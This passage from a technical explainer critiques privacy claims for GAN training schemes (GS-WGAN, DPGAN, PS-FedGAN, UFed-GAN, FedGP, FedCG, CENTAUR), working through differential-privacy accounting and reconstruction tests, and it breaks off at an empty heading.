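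This loss requires a discriminator whose score changes by at most 1 when its input moves a distance of 1. In theory, the best such discriminator has a gradient of length exactly 1 almost everywhere on the real and synthetic data. GS-WGAN encourages this with the penalty term (‖∇D‖ − 1)², computed at blends of real and synthetic samples. Most gradients then have a length close to 1, so clipping at C = 1 barely changes them, and there is no need to search for a good clipping length.

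The penalty only encourages short gradients, so the privacy guarantee has to come from the clipping. With the Wasserstein loss, the clipping does little harm to training.

#### What each generator step costs

In DP-SGD, adding one record adds one clipped gradient to a sum, which changes the sum by at most C. In GS-WGAN, one record may have influenced all of the discriminator's earlier updates, so the discriminators trained with and without it could in principle give opposite gradients for the same synthetic sample. Each gradient has length at most C, so the two can differ by up to 2C, which is 2 here.

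Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ then gives an RDP cost of 2²·λ/(2σ²) = 2λ/σ² at order λ for one synthetic sample. The generator learns from a batch of B samples, and the same record could have affected the gradients for all of them. The costs add up, so each generator step costs

2Bλ/σ².

A DP-SGD step without sampling has a privacy loss of λ/(2σ²), whatever the batch size. With B = 32, the privacy loss of a GS-WGAN step at the same σ is 128 times as large.

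For the same reason, it is not enough to train the discriminator without noise and run standard DP-SGD on the generator's weights. Clipping each synthetic sample's gradient does not limit a real person's influence, because that person's data may have affected every gradient in the batch through the discriminator. The usual reduction in privacy loss from random batches does not apply either, since a record outside the current batch still affects the discriminator.

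GS-WGAN offsets some of the loss by splitting the records into 1,000 subsets and training a discriminator on each. A randomly chosen discriminator guides each generator step, so a given record can affect only about one step in a thousand.

It is unclear how much this reduces the privacy loss, so the published ε values for GS-WGAN deserve caution. All B gradients in a step come from the same discriminator, so when a person's share is drawn, the step releases B noisy messages about it. With B = 32 and σ = 1.07, such a step has a privacy loss of about 56λ. Choosing the share at random lowers a loss that large by at most ln 1000, or about 7. An ε of 10 after the paper's 20,000 steps therefore seems reachable only if the sampling reduction is applied to each gradient separately, as if each had its own random draw. Chen, Kerkouche and Fritz, two of whom also wrote the GS-WGAN paper, later described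 this type of method as making B calls to the Gaussian mechanism per step, "possibly without the advantage of subsampling".

The discriminators can also train on the private data in advance, without noise, because the barrier comes after them. GS-WGAN runs 2,000 such warm-up iterations, pairing each discriminator with a temporary generator. The temporary generators have no privacy guarantee, so the data holder must not publish them.

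| Method | Where the noise enters | Safe to publish | Must stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPGAN, dp-GAN | Sum of clipped gradients in each discriminator step | Discriminator, generator, all intermediate versions, samples | Real batches, gradients before noise |
| PATE-GAN | Counts of teachers' votes on synthetic samples | Student discriminator, generator, samples | Teacher discriminators, exact vote counts |
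| G-PATE | Counts of teachers' votes on gradient bins | Generator, samples | All discriminators, exact vote counts |
| GS-WGAN | Clipped gradient for each synthetic sample | Generator, samples | All discriminators, warm-up generators |

### Which design produced better samples

Researchers commonly test a private GAN by training a classifier on its synthetic samples and measuring the classifier's accuracy on real ones. Chen, Orekondy and Fritz did this with MNIST, a dataset of 60,000 handwritten digits, at a stated ε of 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵. A convolutional network (a common image classifier) reached an accuracy of 0.80 when trained on GS-WGAN's digits, compared with 0.63 for digits from a GAN trained with DP-SGD and 0.99 for real digits. Training on digits from a GAN without privacy protection gave only 0.84, so most of the gap between GS-WGAN and real data came from using GAN samples, not from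 the privacy protection.

The advantage was less consistent for other classifiers. Averaged over thirteen types of classifier, accuracy was 0.60 for GS-WGAN and 0.52 for the DP-SGD GAN, but with random forests it was 0.52 for GS-WGAN and 0.63 for the DP-SGD GAN.

The baseline is a bigger problem for this comparison. Long and colleagues measured the same kind of DP-SGD GAN on MNIST at the same ε and got 0.80, not 0.63. They reported 0.81 for their G-PATE, while Chen, Orekondy and Fritz got 0.51 with the convolutional network when they ran G-PATE's code. Each team's method came out ahead in its own experiments, and the differences between teams were larger than the differences they set out to show.

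*Private GANs, Revisited* (Bie, Kamath and Zhang, 2023) argues that training the discriminator with DP-SGD had worked badly because the noise weakens the discriminator but not the generator. In ordinary training, the discriminator classified about 60% of samples correctly just before each generator step. With DP-SGD, its accuracy immediately fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and did not recover, so the generator had almost nothing to learn from.

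The remedy was to take many discriminator steps for each generator step. On MNIST, increasing the number from 1 to 50 raised the classifier's accuracy from 40.3% to 93.0%. This did not weaken the privacy guarantee, because the number of noisy discriminator steps stayed at 450,000 and only the number of generator steps fell, to 9,000.

The best ratio of discriminator steps to generator steps depends on the settings. With 10 discriminator steps per generator step, the best images appeared early, at an ε of about 2.85, and later training made them worse as the generator began to produce near-copies of a few digits. With 200, the generator took too few steps to finish learning before the privacy budget ran out. Bie and colleagues also tried keeping one discriminator step per generator step and reducing the noise, which uses up the budget in fewer steps, but the best accuracy they got that way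 was 57.5%.

Larger batches and a ratio that adapts during training raised the accuracy to 95.1%. The adaptive rule increases the number of discriminator steps when the discriminator is doing poorly. Bie and colleagues measured the discriminator's accuracy only on synthetic samples, because measuring it on real data would have used some of the privacy budget. Measuring it on synthetic samples uses none, by post-processing.

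At ε = 1, the improved DPGAN reached 81.3% accuracy. Bie and colleagues collected figures from earlier papers for comparison: 58.8% for G-PATE and 14.3% for GS-WGAN, which is not much better than guessing among ten digits. They calculated ε from the steps, noise and sampling rate of a single run, so it does not account for the search for good settings.

Bie and colleagues concluded that earlier DPGANs performed poorly because of poor training choices, not the method. That removed the main practical reason for leaving the discriminator unprotected, at least on small images. In concurrent work, a diffusion model (a network that makes images by gradually removing noise) from Tim Dockhorn and colleagues reached 97.3% on MNIST at ε = 10. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues now recommend diffusion models over GANs for most private image data.

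### GANs whose data stay with several clients

In federated training, the guarantee has to cover the messages to the server as well as the finished model. Sean Augenstein and colleagues built the first well-known private federated GAN. Clients train the discriminator locally and send their updates to the server, which combines them and then adds noise. The clients have to trust the server because it receives their updates without noise.

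Chen, Orekondy and Fritz adapted GS-WGAN so that the clients add the noise. The server holds the generator and sends synthetic samples to a client. The client updates its own discriminator, which never leaves the device, and returns a clipped, noisy gradient for each sample. Sending these gradients instead of a full set of discriminator updates reduced communication from 39 million bytes per generator step to about 150,000.

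GS-WGAN and an earlier system were tested on a debugging task with handwritten characters from several thousand users. Some devices had a fault that inverted the pixel colours, and an engineer was supposed to notice it from generated images, without seeing any real ones. GS-WGAN made the fault clearly visible, and its images were better than the earlier system's.

The privacy guarantee, however, was practically meaningless. The paper reports ε = 599 with δ = 0.00115, which is about one divided by the 866 users in the test of image quality. An ε of 599 permits a ratio of roughly 10²⁶⁰ between the two probabilities in the definition. The earlier system's ε was about 10,000 times larger. The point where noise is added determines which parts a guarantee can cover, but the guarantee is useful only if there is enough noise.

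### A checklist for sending the discriminator at every step

Suppose a hospital trains a discriminator on patient scans. After every training step, the hospital sends a server the discriminator's current weights, a batch of noise vectors z and a label for each vector, such as a diagnosis. The server uses these to update a generator. Chen, Kerkouche and Fritz recommend starting any privacy analysis by listing everything an outsider could access. Here, the list contains every intermediate discriminator and all the noise vectors and labels.

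The noise vectors reveal nothing by themselves if the hospital draws them independently of the patients' data, but they can help an attacker. The server has the generator, so if the hospital used these vectors in training, the server can use them and the labels to recreate the synthetic batch and calculate its effect on the discriminator. With plain gradient descent and a known learning rate, it can subtract this effect from the change in the discriminator's weights. This leaves the average gradient on the real patients, even if their scans never leave the hospital.

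For the scheme to be differentially private, the hospital would have to settle six matters.

1. The unit of protection. The hospital should count all of a patient's scans as one unit and state whether neighbouring datasets differ by adding or by replacing a unit. Photographs are harder, because a person may appear in a picture that someone else contributed. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues note that finding everyone in a set of pictures might require facial recognition, which raises privacy problems of its own.

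2. Clipping. The hospital has to clip each patient's total contribution to the discriminator's gradient, including any gradient penalty that uses real scans. Gradients from purely synthetic samples need no clipping for the sake of privacy. The discriminator cannot contain batch normalisation.

3. Noise. The noise has to enter the summed gradient before the hospital updates the discriminator, since the updated weights go straight to the server. DPGAN fits this scheme, and so does PATE-GAN if the hospital sends only the student. GS-WGAN and G-PATE do not fit, because they leave the discriminators unprotected.

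4. Labels. If the hospital copies the labels from the real batch, it sends private diagnoses without any protection. It can avoid this by drawing labels uniformly at random, as GS-WGAN does. If the labels should follow the real proportions, the hospital has to estimate those proportions privately. Long and colleagues did so for a dataset of card payments, using ε = 0.01 of a total of 1. Noise at that level has a standard deviation of about 141 on a simple count, and the dataset contained only 492 fraudulent payments, so cheap estimates of rare classes can be far off. Drawing real batches class by class causes a separate problem, since the standard accounting assumes that every record has the same independent chance of selection.

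5. The account over all rounds. The hospital has to count every discriminator step, including any warm-up on private data and any trial runs to choose settings. It can claim the reduction from random sampling only if the server cannot tell which patients were in each batch. The account must also include messages that the server never uses. In GS-WGAN's published federated algorithm, the client returns noisy gradients after each discriminator update, although the generator learns only from the last set.

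6. Who adds the noise. If the hospital does not trust the server, it has to add enough noise itself before sending anything. For a single hospital protecting individual patients, this is the same as running DP-SGD locally, and it costs no more accuracy than it would with a trusted server. Protecting a whole client, such as one person's phone, from the server is much harder, because a single device would have to add enough noise to hide its entire contribution. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues consider that impractical for networks of phones.

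Several hospitals training together could each add part of the noise and hide their individual updates, as NIST describes. But if some hospitals disconnect in the middle of a round, their part of the noise is lost, and the guarantee can weaken without anyone noticing. The hospitals could instead use a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the server's hardware that its operator cannot inspect. Each hospital encrypts its data so that only approved, publicly auditable code inside that area can read it, and the code adds all the noise before releasing anything. Google uses such a system to find new words typed on its phone keyboard, but Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues describe its use for training generative models as a promising direction rather than established practice.

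Lyu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fair and Privacy-Preserving Federated Deep Models*, object to server-side noise because the server sees every client's update before adding the noise. In their system, clients exchange differentially private synthetic samples to judge one another's data, but the later model updates are protected with encryption instead of noise. Encryption hides an update from anyone without the key, but it doesn't limit what the decrypted model reveals about the records it was trained on.

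## The privacy arguments for sharing only half of a GAN

Several research teams have designed federated GANs in which each client shares one of its two networks without adding noise and keeps the other secret. They argue that this protects the client's records because an outsider never holds the complete GAN. Keeping one network secret can stop some attackers, but it cannot make the release differentially private, which can be proved in a few lines.

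### Why a release without noise forces δ to 1

Let f be a fixed function, meaning one that always gives the same output for the same data. Suppose that D and D′ are neighbouring datasets and that f(D) differs from f(D′). Let S be the set whose only member is f(D). The output lands in S with probability 1 under D and probability 0 under D′, so the definition of differential privacy requires

1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ.

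Multiplying zero by e^ε gives zero for any ε, so δ has to be 1. With δ = 1, the inequality holds for every procedure, including one that publishes all the raw records, so it guarantees no privacy.

Even if f publishes very little, it can still fail to be differentially private. Suppose a hospital trains a discriminator with a deterministic procedure and publishes a single weight, rounded to a whole number. If one patient's record moves that weight from 0.49 to 0.51, the published number changes from 0 to 1, and δ is 1. Dropping layers, withholding a network and rounding are also deterministic, so they don't make deterministic training differentially private.

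An exact release can still be harmless in practice. *Differential privacy with partial knowledge* (2019) gives the example of a referendum in which an attacker already knows 99% of the votes. The other 100,000 votes leave enough uncertainty that the exact result does not reveal how any one person voted. But this argument requires stating what the attacker does not know and calculating how much protection that gives. The designers of the GAN schemes below did not do this for the weights they share.

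Training software usually picks the starting weights and batches at random, so the proof above, which assumes that training is a fixed function, does not apply directly. But randomness helps only if the same models can come out of both datasets. Suppose all the random choices come from a 32-bit seed. Each dataset can then produce at most about 4.3 billion different models. If no model can come from both datasets, the set of models that D can produce has probability 1 under D and 0 under D′, and δ is 1 again.

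*An Empirical Study on the Intrinsic Privacy of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2019) estimated how much privacy ordinary training randomness provides for logistic regression, a far simpler model than a GAN. Across four datasets, the estimated ε ranged from 3.95 to 23.10, or from 1.25 to 4.22 with a tighter, measured sensitivity. The random choice of examples almost always changed the weights more than a change in the data did. These results are encouraging, but they are specific to those datasets and depend on assumptions about the randomness. They do not provide a bound for every pair of neighbouring datasets or carry over to neural networks.

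### How PS-FedGAN shares a discriminator

*PS-FedGAN* (Wijesinghe, Zhang and Ding, 2023) proposes a scheme in which clients share only their discriminators. The scheme is meant for clients with very different data, such as clinics that treat different groups of patients. It assumes that the server is reliable and that an attacker can listen to everything the clients send to the server.

Before training, each client agrees with the server on a generator design and a secret seed. Both use the seed to set the generator's starting weights, so the client's generator and the server's copy begin identical. Each training step then goes like this:

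1. The client updates its discriminator on a batch of real images and a batch of synthetic ones.
2. The client sends the server the discriminator's weights, together with the noise vectors and labels for the next generator update.
3. The client updates its generator.
4. The server makes the same update to its copy.

The labels are random, so they don't reveal the real ones. After a set number of steps, the server draws synthetic images from its copies of all the clients' generators, adds a little real data of its own, and trains a classifier for everyone. Sending only the discriminator also saves bandwidth: for handwritten digits, each message contains 1.5 million numbers instead of 3 million.

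### What the server can rebuild

Wijesinghe and colleagues support the design with five propositions. Proposition 1 restates a standard result about GANs. If the real data have density p_data and the generator's samples have density p_g, the ideal discriminator is

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)).

The server's copy of the generator has no effect on the client's training, so the result still holds. According to Proposition 2, the client's generator and the server's copy converge to the same network, which reproduces the client's data. The two stay identical because they start from the same weights and make the same updates. As with any GAN, they match the data exactly only in the ideal case.

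Both propositions are about training, not privacy, but they show how much the server learns. After every step it has the client's exact generator as well as the discriminator, which is the complete GAN that the scheme was supposed to avoid sharing. The server can also rearrange the formula for the ideal discriminator to recover the density of the data:

p_data(x) = p_g(x) · D(x) / (1 − D(x)).

If the generator's density at some image is 0.02 and an ideal discriminator scores the image 0.8, the density of the client's data there is 0.02 × 0.8/0.2 = 0.08. A GAN's generator produces samples, not densities, but the server can get the same effect by weighting each sample by D/(1 − D), where D is its score. An image with a score of 0.8 then gets a weight of 4, and one with a score of 0.2 gets a weight of 1/4. The server can therefore correct the generator's mistakes before training has finished,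 to the extent that the real discriminator approximates the ideal one.

In practice, training data are always a finite set of records, which makes the problem worse. The formula implies that the ideal discriminator would then return 1 for each training record and 0 for everything else, so anyone who had it could check whether a given record was used in training. Real discriminators fall well short of this, but attackers have used their scores for the same purpose.

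Proposition 3 is the main argument that the method protects against eavesdroppers. It states that a generator will fail to capture the client's data if its design or weights ever differ from those of the client's generator, even in a single round. The proof assumes that the GAN optimum is unique. However, the standard theorem shows only that the optimal distribution of samples is unique, and many different sets of weights produce the same distribution.

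Swapping two units in one of the generator's hidden layers, along with all their connections, gives a simple counterexample. This changes the list of weights, but the network produces the same images and responds to training in the same way, so it captures the data exactly as well as the original. Proposition 3 is therefore false as stated. An attacker with the wrong starting weights may still fail, but that has to be tested by experiment.

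### The claim of differential privacy

Wijesinghe and colleagues then argue that whatever an attacker reconstructs is differentially private. They are right that, by post-processing, every generator computed from a differentially private discriminator is also differentially private. But nothing in the training makes the discriminator differentially private, because the client does not clip its gradients or add noise to them.

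In Proposition 4, Wijesinghe and colleagues rely instead on errors in transmission. The client may round the weights before sending them (quantisation), and the channel may add noise. They conclude that the received discriminator is differentially private "on" the original weights, which treats the weights as the private data. To protect patients' records, they would also need a limit on how far one record can move the weights, which clipping provides in DP-SGD. They do not give such a limit, an amount of noise or an ε.

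The client sends a new discriminator after every step, but without an ε for each message, the privacy loss cannot be added up over the rounds. Ordinary rounding does not provide an ε, because it adds no randomness. Some quantisation methods add calibrated randomness and have privacy proofs, but PS-FedGAN does not specify such a method.

Transmission noise would also break the scheme. If the server received a slightly wrong discriminator, its copy of the generator would drift away from the client's and, by Proposition 3, fail to capture the data. In the journal version, Wijesinghe and colleagues leave imperfect links out of the analysis and note that the system could retransmit lost packets. The server would then receive the weights without the noise that Proposition 4 requires.

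No useful differential privacy guarantee holds against the server. The server has the discriminator before each step, and it also has the synthetic batch, since the published pseudocode appears to reuse the same noise vectors. The only remaining randomness is the choice of real images. Suppose a patient's record has a 1% chance of being in each batch, and that no batch without it would produce exactly the same update. If the record is in the data, there is a 63% chance that the server receives an update that would be impossible without it within a hundred steps, so δ is at least 0.63 for every ε. After a thousand steps, δ is at least 0.9999.

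Wijesinghe and colleagues also argue from mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another on average. They point out that the weights cannot carry more information about the data than the data themselves do. This is true of anything computed from the data. If the owner of a database of 1,000 random secret bits publishes 999 of them, the published bits carry less information than the whole database. The inequality therefore holds for disastrous releases as well as private ones.

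Proposition 5 states that the scheme preserves privacy compared with sharing all the data, but the same would be true of publishing all the records except one.

### The seed as a password

The protection in PS-FedGAN comes from the secret seed and the generator's design. An eavesdropper who records every message and later obtains both can replay the training to reproduce the client's generator. Wijesinghe and colleagues argue that attackers would struggle to guess the design because so many are possible, and that they would have to intercept every round from the start. These obstacles may be real, but they depend on how well two organisations keep the seed and design secret.

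A client and a server that can share a secret seed can also share an encryption key. Encrypting the messages would hide the discriminator from the eavesdropper completely, without relying on an unusual generator design. Neither the secret seed nor encryption protects the client from the server, which needs the seed, or from someone who breaks into the server.

DP-SGD also depends on keeping its random noise secret. But recipients of the model don't need the noise, and the data holder can delete it after training.

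### Accuracy and reconstruction tests

The scheme does well on accuracy. Wijesinghe and colleagues divided four image datasets among ten clients so that each client had images of only one class, a very hard setting for ordinary federated learning. This table gives the final classifier's accuracy in per cent.

| Method | MNIST digits | Fashion-MNIST clothing | SVHN house numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs |
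|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federated averaging | 83.44 | 16.50 | 14.05 | 18.36 |
| SDA-FL, an earlier GAN-sharing method | 98.19 | 85.70 | 88.46 | 37.70 |
| Sharing the full GAN | 98.41 | 88.77 | 91.92 | 66.98 |
| PS-FedGAN | 98.31 | 88.42 | 91.73 | 66.96 |
| PS-FedGAN, no real data on the server | 97.25 | 88.32 | 91.52 | 58.60 |

PS-FedGAN performs almost as well as full sharing because the server ends up with the same generator either way. Its lead over other methods shrinks as the clients' data become more alike. With three classes per client, SDA-FL is more accurate on photographs, at 84.56% against 82.05% for PS-FedGAN. In the PS-FedGAN preprint, the server holds 10% of the real photographs for that test, but the journal version gives the same 82.05% with 1%.

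For the privacy tests, Wijesinghe and colleagues gave an attacker the messages from every step, the exact design of the generator, and all its starting weights with one small error. In one experiment, they introduced the error by multiplying the first layer's weights by a factor just below 1. The attacker then trained its own generator alongside the client and the server. Three clients held two, three and five classes of handwritten digits, and a classifier checked whether the attacker's images showed the right digits.

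The attacker's generator collapsed and produced one meaningless image for each client. The images scored close to zero on structural similarity, where 1 means identical images. Wijesinghe and colleagues explain that the generator finds an image that passes the discriminator and then stops learning. In an ordinary GAN the discriminator would learn to reject that image, but here the discriminator trains only against the client's generator.

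The journal version reports the classifier's accuracy, as a percentage, for four values of r and for clients with two, three and five classes.

| r | Does a computer store r as exactly 1? | Attacker's images | Server's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 10⁻⁴ | No | 49.6, 33.9, 20.5 | 99.1, 99.0, 97.2 |
| 1 − 10⁻⁷ | No | 49.3, 33.2, 19.5 | 99.8, 97.3, 96.1 |
| 1 − 10⁻¹⁵ | Yes, in 32-bit arithmetic | 49.4, 33.0, 19.9 | 99.8, 96.8, 96.9 |
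| 1 − 10⁻²¹ | Yes, in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic | 50.3, 33.4, 20.6 | 99.8, 97.5, 97.5 |

The attacker does no better than guessing among two, three or five classes. But the last row cannot be read literally. Even 64-bit arithmetic rounds 1 − 10⁻²¹ to exactly 1, because the numbers it can represent just below 1 are about 10⁻¹⁶ apart. The experiments used PyTorch, which defaults to 32-bit arithmetic, where 1 − 10⁻¹⁵ also rounds to 1.

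In that row, unless the researchers used special high-precision software, the attacker had exactly the same starting weights, design and messages as the server, so it should have produced the same images. Yet the server's images scored above 97% and the attacker's scored at chance. Something other than the error in the weights must have made the attacker fail, perhaps a bug or a difference in how random layers were handled. The table therefore does not show that a tiny error defeats an attacker.

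The second row also raises a practical problem. Errors of about one part in ten million are normal in 32-bit arithmetic, and different processors often round the same sum differently. If an error that small ruins the attacker's generator, it could also ruin the server's copy whenever the client uses different hardware.

In another experiment, Wijesinghe and colleagues multiplied the first layer's biases by r instead. The attacker's images became more recognisable as r rose from 0.1 to 0.999999, so an attacker with a good approximation of the starting weights learns something. The tests are still reasonable evidence that an eavesdropper who copies the server's procedure from a poor starting point will fail. They did not cover attackers who use the discriminator directly, such as to test membership or to recover the gradient on real images from two successive discriminators.

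### UFed-GAN: sending gradients instead of weights

*UFed-GAN* (Wijesinghe, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adapted the idea for devices too weak to train a GAN, such as cameras and sensors. The server holds the generator and discriminator and sends the discriminator to the client. The client runs one batch of real images through it and returns the loss and gradient. The server adds the gradient from its own synthetic images and updates both networks.

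UFed-GAN gives the client's device much less work than PS-FedGAN does, but the client's message reveals more. The client sends the server the gradient on real images directly, without clipping or noise, whereas in PS-FedGAN the server has to work out that gradient from successive discriminators.

Wijesinghe and colleagues tested an eavesdropper that knew the generator's design but started from different random weights. After 100 rounds on pictures of clothing, the eavesdropper's Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when generated images are statistically closer to real ones, was 566.83, compared with 172.06 for the server. The eavesdropper's inception score, which rewards clear and varied images, was 1.01, barely above the minimum of 1, which suggests that its generator had also collapsed. The researchers did not test gradient inversion, in which an attacker searches for images that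 would produce the observed gradient, and they report no ε.

Adding DP-SGD would also require a different discriminator, because UFed-GAN's has batch normalisation.

### Sharing only the generator

Other schemes keep the discriminator secret and share the generator, since the generator never processes a real record. In *Federated Generative Privacy* (FedGP; Triastcyn and Faltings, 2019), each client trains both networks and sends only the generator's updates. A cryptographic protocol lets the server see the average update but not the individual ones. The server returns the averaged generator to all clients, and anyone can then train a classifier on its synthetic images.

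The generator still learns from the records through the discriminator's feedback. Privacy methods such as GS-WGAN add noise to this feedback, whereas FedGP passes it on unchanged. FedGP's cryptography protects the individual updates but not the averaged generator.

Triastcyn and Faltings say they did not use differential privacy because they "found it extremely difficult" to train GANs with the noise that a meaningful guarantee requires. They knew of no method that worked beyond very simple datasets. This was a fair description in 2019. Bie and colleagues later succeeded on MNIST, but that is also a very simple dataset, so the difficulty may well remain for complex images.

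FedGP's own accuracy on MNIST ranged from 79.45% to 96.88%, depending mainly on how many images each client had.

#### An average instead of a worst case

In FedGP, Triastcyn and Faltings report differential average-case privacy in place of ε. Differential privacy limits the privacy loss for every output, apart from the allowance δ. The blog *Ted is writing things* describes variants that instead average the loss over all possible outputs. Differential average-case privacy requires such an average, for data from an observed distribution, to stay below a number μ except with a small probability γ.

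The reported values of μ look excellent. With γ = 10⁻¹⁵, μ was 0.0117 for clients with about 500 digits each and 0.0009 for a dataset of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. Triastcyn and Faltings interpret these values to mean that the probability of a typical outcome changes by about 1% or less.

A generator can have a small average privacy loss and still seriously compromise one person's privacy. Suppose that a generator reproduces one patient's scan in one of every thousand samples, but would produce such an image once in a million samples if the scan were not in its training data. The privacy loss for that image is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. The average absolute loss over all outputs is about 0.008, less than the reported 0.0117. Someone who draws 10,000 samples will find about ten copies of the scan, compared with a 1% chance of finding even one if the patient had not taken part.

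The average also reflects typical records. Dwork and Roth discuss the argument that a technique is adequate if it exposes "just a few" people. They do not dismiss it, since society has to weigh costs against benefits, but they note that the unusual people such a technique exposes may be the ones who most need privacy. *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy* explains that average-case definitions tempt researchers because assuming a distribution allows a more realistic attacker than one who already knows almost the whole dataset.

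The values of μ are estimates, not proven limits. The direct method would be to repeatedly remove a record, retrain the GAN and compare the results, but Triastcyn and Faltings considered that too much computation. Instead, they generate one synthetic dataset, pick a real record, and delete the synthetic images most similar to it. They then estimate how much the remaining synthetic dataset differs from the full one.

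This assumes that losing a record would remove only a few similar images, but a privacy analysis has to determine how the generator would change. An earlier account of the framework, *Generating Artificial Data for Private Deep Learning* (2018), used a different rule of thumb, attributing the whole difference between the real and synthetic data to one point. Triastcyn and Faltings acknowledge that their measure is weaker than differential privacy but consider it better than no estimate.

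They also tried to reconstruct faces from classifiers. Face-recognition software detected a face in 25.5% of the images reconstructed from a classifier trained on real photographs, but in only 1.2% of those from a classifier trained on FedGP's synthetic photographs. This is good evidence that training a classifier on synthetic data can protect it. They did not attack the generator, although every client receives its weights in each round. They left out a membership inference attack because it did little better than guessing even against the unprotected classifier.

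#### A proof for samples without noise

*On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) proves a guarantee for samples from a GAN trained without added noise, under mathematical conditions on the networks and the training. It limits the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average privacy loss, between the generators trained on neighbouring datasets. If the divergences in the two directions add up to at most s, the release satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy for every ε, with

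δ = s / (ε(1 − e^−ε)).

At ε = 1, δ is about 1.6 times s. The limit on s falls as the training set grows but rises in proportion to the number of samples released. If s were 0.0001 for one sample, releasing a thousand would raise it to 0.1 and δ to about 0.16, far above the usual limit on δ, so only very small releases could come close to meeting that limit.

FedGP's figure would guarantee little even if somebody proved it. By the same formula, if 0.0117 were a true limit on the divergence in each direction for every pair of neighbours, δ at ε = 1 would be about 0.037 for a single sample. The proof in *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* also covers only samples, so it gives no guarantee when a data holder publishes the generator's weights.

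#### FedCG and the cost of noise

*FedCG* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2021) combines a shared generator with a split classifier. The early layers of each client's image classifier, called the extractor, turn an image into a list of features, and the later layers turn those features into a label. The client trains a GAN whose generator imitates the features rather than the images. It then sends the generator and the classifier's later layers to the server, and keeps the extractor and the discriminator.

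Wu and colleagues argue that FedCG makes leakage much less likely because no shared model has direct access to the original data. But the client trains the later layers on features of real images together with their true labels. Their own paper cites research showing that an attacker can recover labels from the gradients of a model's last layer, which FedCG shares.

They tested FedCG with deep leakage from gradients, an attack that adjusts a random image until it produces the same gradient as the private one. They measured how closely the two images matched by peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels. A higher number means a closer match, and a drop of ten decibels means ten times the squared error. On CIFAR-10, the attack scored 24.14 when clients shared the whole classifier and 8.99 against FedCG, where the reconstructed images showed no clear pattern. The test was severe in one respect,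 because the attacker had the gradient for a single image, whereas FedCG's server sees weights only after 20 passes through a client's data.

A simpler scheme that shared the later layers but no generator scored 6.23 and also beat FedCG on the other two datasets. The generator therefore seems to have helped the attacker somewhat, though not enough to produce a recognisable image.

Wu and colleagues avoid noise because it reduces accuracy, which they measured by adding Gaussian noise to ordinary federated learning. On CIFAR-10, a noise variance of 0.001 cut accuracy from 47.23% to 37.5%, while the attack's score was still 20.30. A variance of 0.1 cut accuracy to 35.4% and the attack's score to 6.81, which is somewhat better protection than FedCG's. They do not report clipping or an ε, so their figures do not show how much any particular guarantee would reduce accuracy.

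DP-SGD would add a lot of noise for clients this small. Each has 2,000 images and makes 2,000 passes in batches of 16, which is 250,000 steps. To protect each image from the server with ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a client would need a noise multiplier of about 7, according to the approximation for random batches. The noise in the average gradient would then have a standard deviation of about 0.43 times the clipping length in every coordinate. In a network with 60,000 weights, the noise vector would be about a hundred times as long as the largest possible average gradient.

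Larger batches, fewer passes over the data, or more data per client would reduce the noise. FedCG avoids this loss of accuracy because it does not provide a differential privacy guarantee, and Wu and colleagues leave a theoretical analysis of its privacy to future work.

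## When sharing less does strengthen a guarantee

PS-FedGAN, FedGP and FedCG withhold part of a model instead of adding noise, but a data holder can do both. If clipping and calibrated noise protect everything the data holder releases, keeping the rest secret can lower ε for the same noise, or improve accuracy for the same ε. These gains depend on certain information staying hidden from the observer.

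### Sharing only the common layers

Shen, Hassani and colleagues (2023), in *Share Your Representation Only*, propose a method called CENTAUR, in which clients train the early, feature-extracting layers of an image classifier together and each client keeps a small final part, the head, of its own. The guarantee treats everything one user contributes as one unit. Each round goes like this:

1. The server sends the shared layers to a random sample of clients.
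2. Each client fits its own head to its data, with the shared layers fixed.
3. The client trains its copy of the shared layers for several steps and returns the change.
4. The server clips each client's change, adds the changes together with Gaussian noise, and updates the shared layers.

The heads need no noise because they never leave the clients. Adding noise to fewer weights helps a little, but leaving out 10% of them shortens the noise vector by only about 5%, because its length grows with the square root of the number of weights. In CENTAUR, the shared layers hold most of the weights.

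Shen and colleagues attribute the larger gain to clipping. If one client has only pictures of cats and dogs and another has only ships and trucks, their updates change a common head in different ways and stay large even when the common model is as good as it can be. A short clipping length then distorts the average, while a long one requires more noise. Clients disagree much less about which features are useful, so their updates to the shared layers shrink during training and a short clipping length does little harm.

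The table gives test accuracy in per cent at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. "Training alone" means each client uses only its own data, without noise. In the next column, clients train the whole model together under differential privacy, then each refits the head on its own data.

| Dataset | Clients | Classes per client | Training alone | Sharing the whole model | CENTAUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 500 | 5 | 50.03 | 46.17 | 53.23 |
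| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 2 | 74.06 | 57.02 | 76.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 5 | 44.60 | 37.15 | 49.92 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 1,000 | 5 | 39.20 | 22.17 | 44.54 |
| EMNIST characters | 1,000 | 5 | 93.47 | 91.32 | 94.17 |
| EMNIST | 2,000 | 5 | 90.67 | 86.85 | 92.79 |

In all six settings, clients who shared the whole model did worse than they would have by training alone. CENTAUR beat training alone every time, but by at most 5.3 points, and by less than one point in one setting.

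Shen and colleagues also prove a gain for a simplified model in which both the shared layers and the heads are linear. With d input features and n clients, their result requires the product of the error and ε to be at least about d/n, compared with d^1.5/n for the best earlier result. For images of 784 pixels, this allows an error 28 times smaller at the same ε, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof assumes that all clients share one set of useful features and that the labels contain no errors.

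Some real clients may fit that assumption better than others. In *Federated Learning with Partial Model Personalization*, Pillutla, Malik and colleagues (2022) studied accuracy rather than privacy on image, text and speech tasks. They found that keeping a small fraction of the weights personal to each device gave most of the benefit of a fully personal model, but that some devices lost accuracy even though the average improved.

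CENTAUR's guarantee covers only the shared layers. If users also published their heads, each user's own head might reveal a great deal about them, although everyone else's heads together would still reveal little. For example, a user whose data contained only cats and dogs will have a head that recognises only cats and dogs.

### Hiding who takes part

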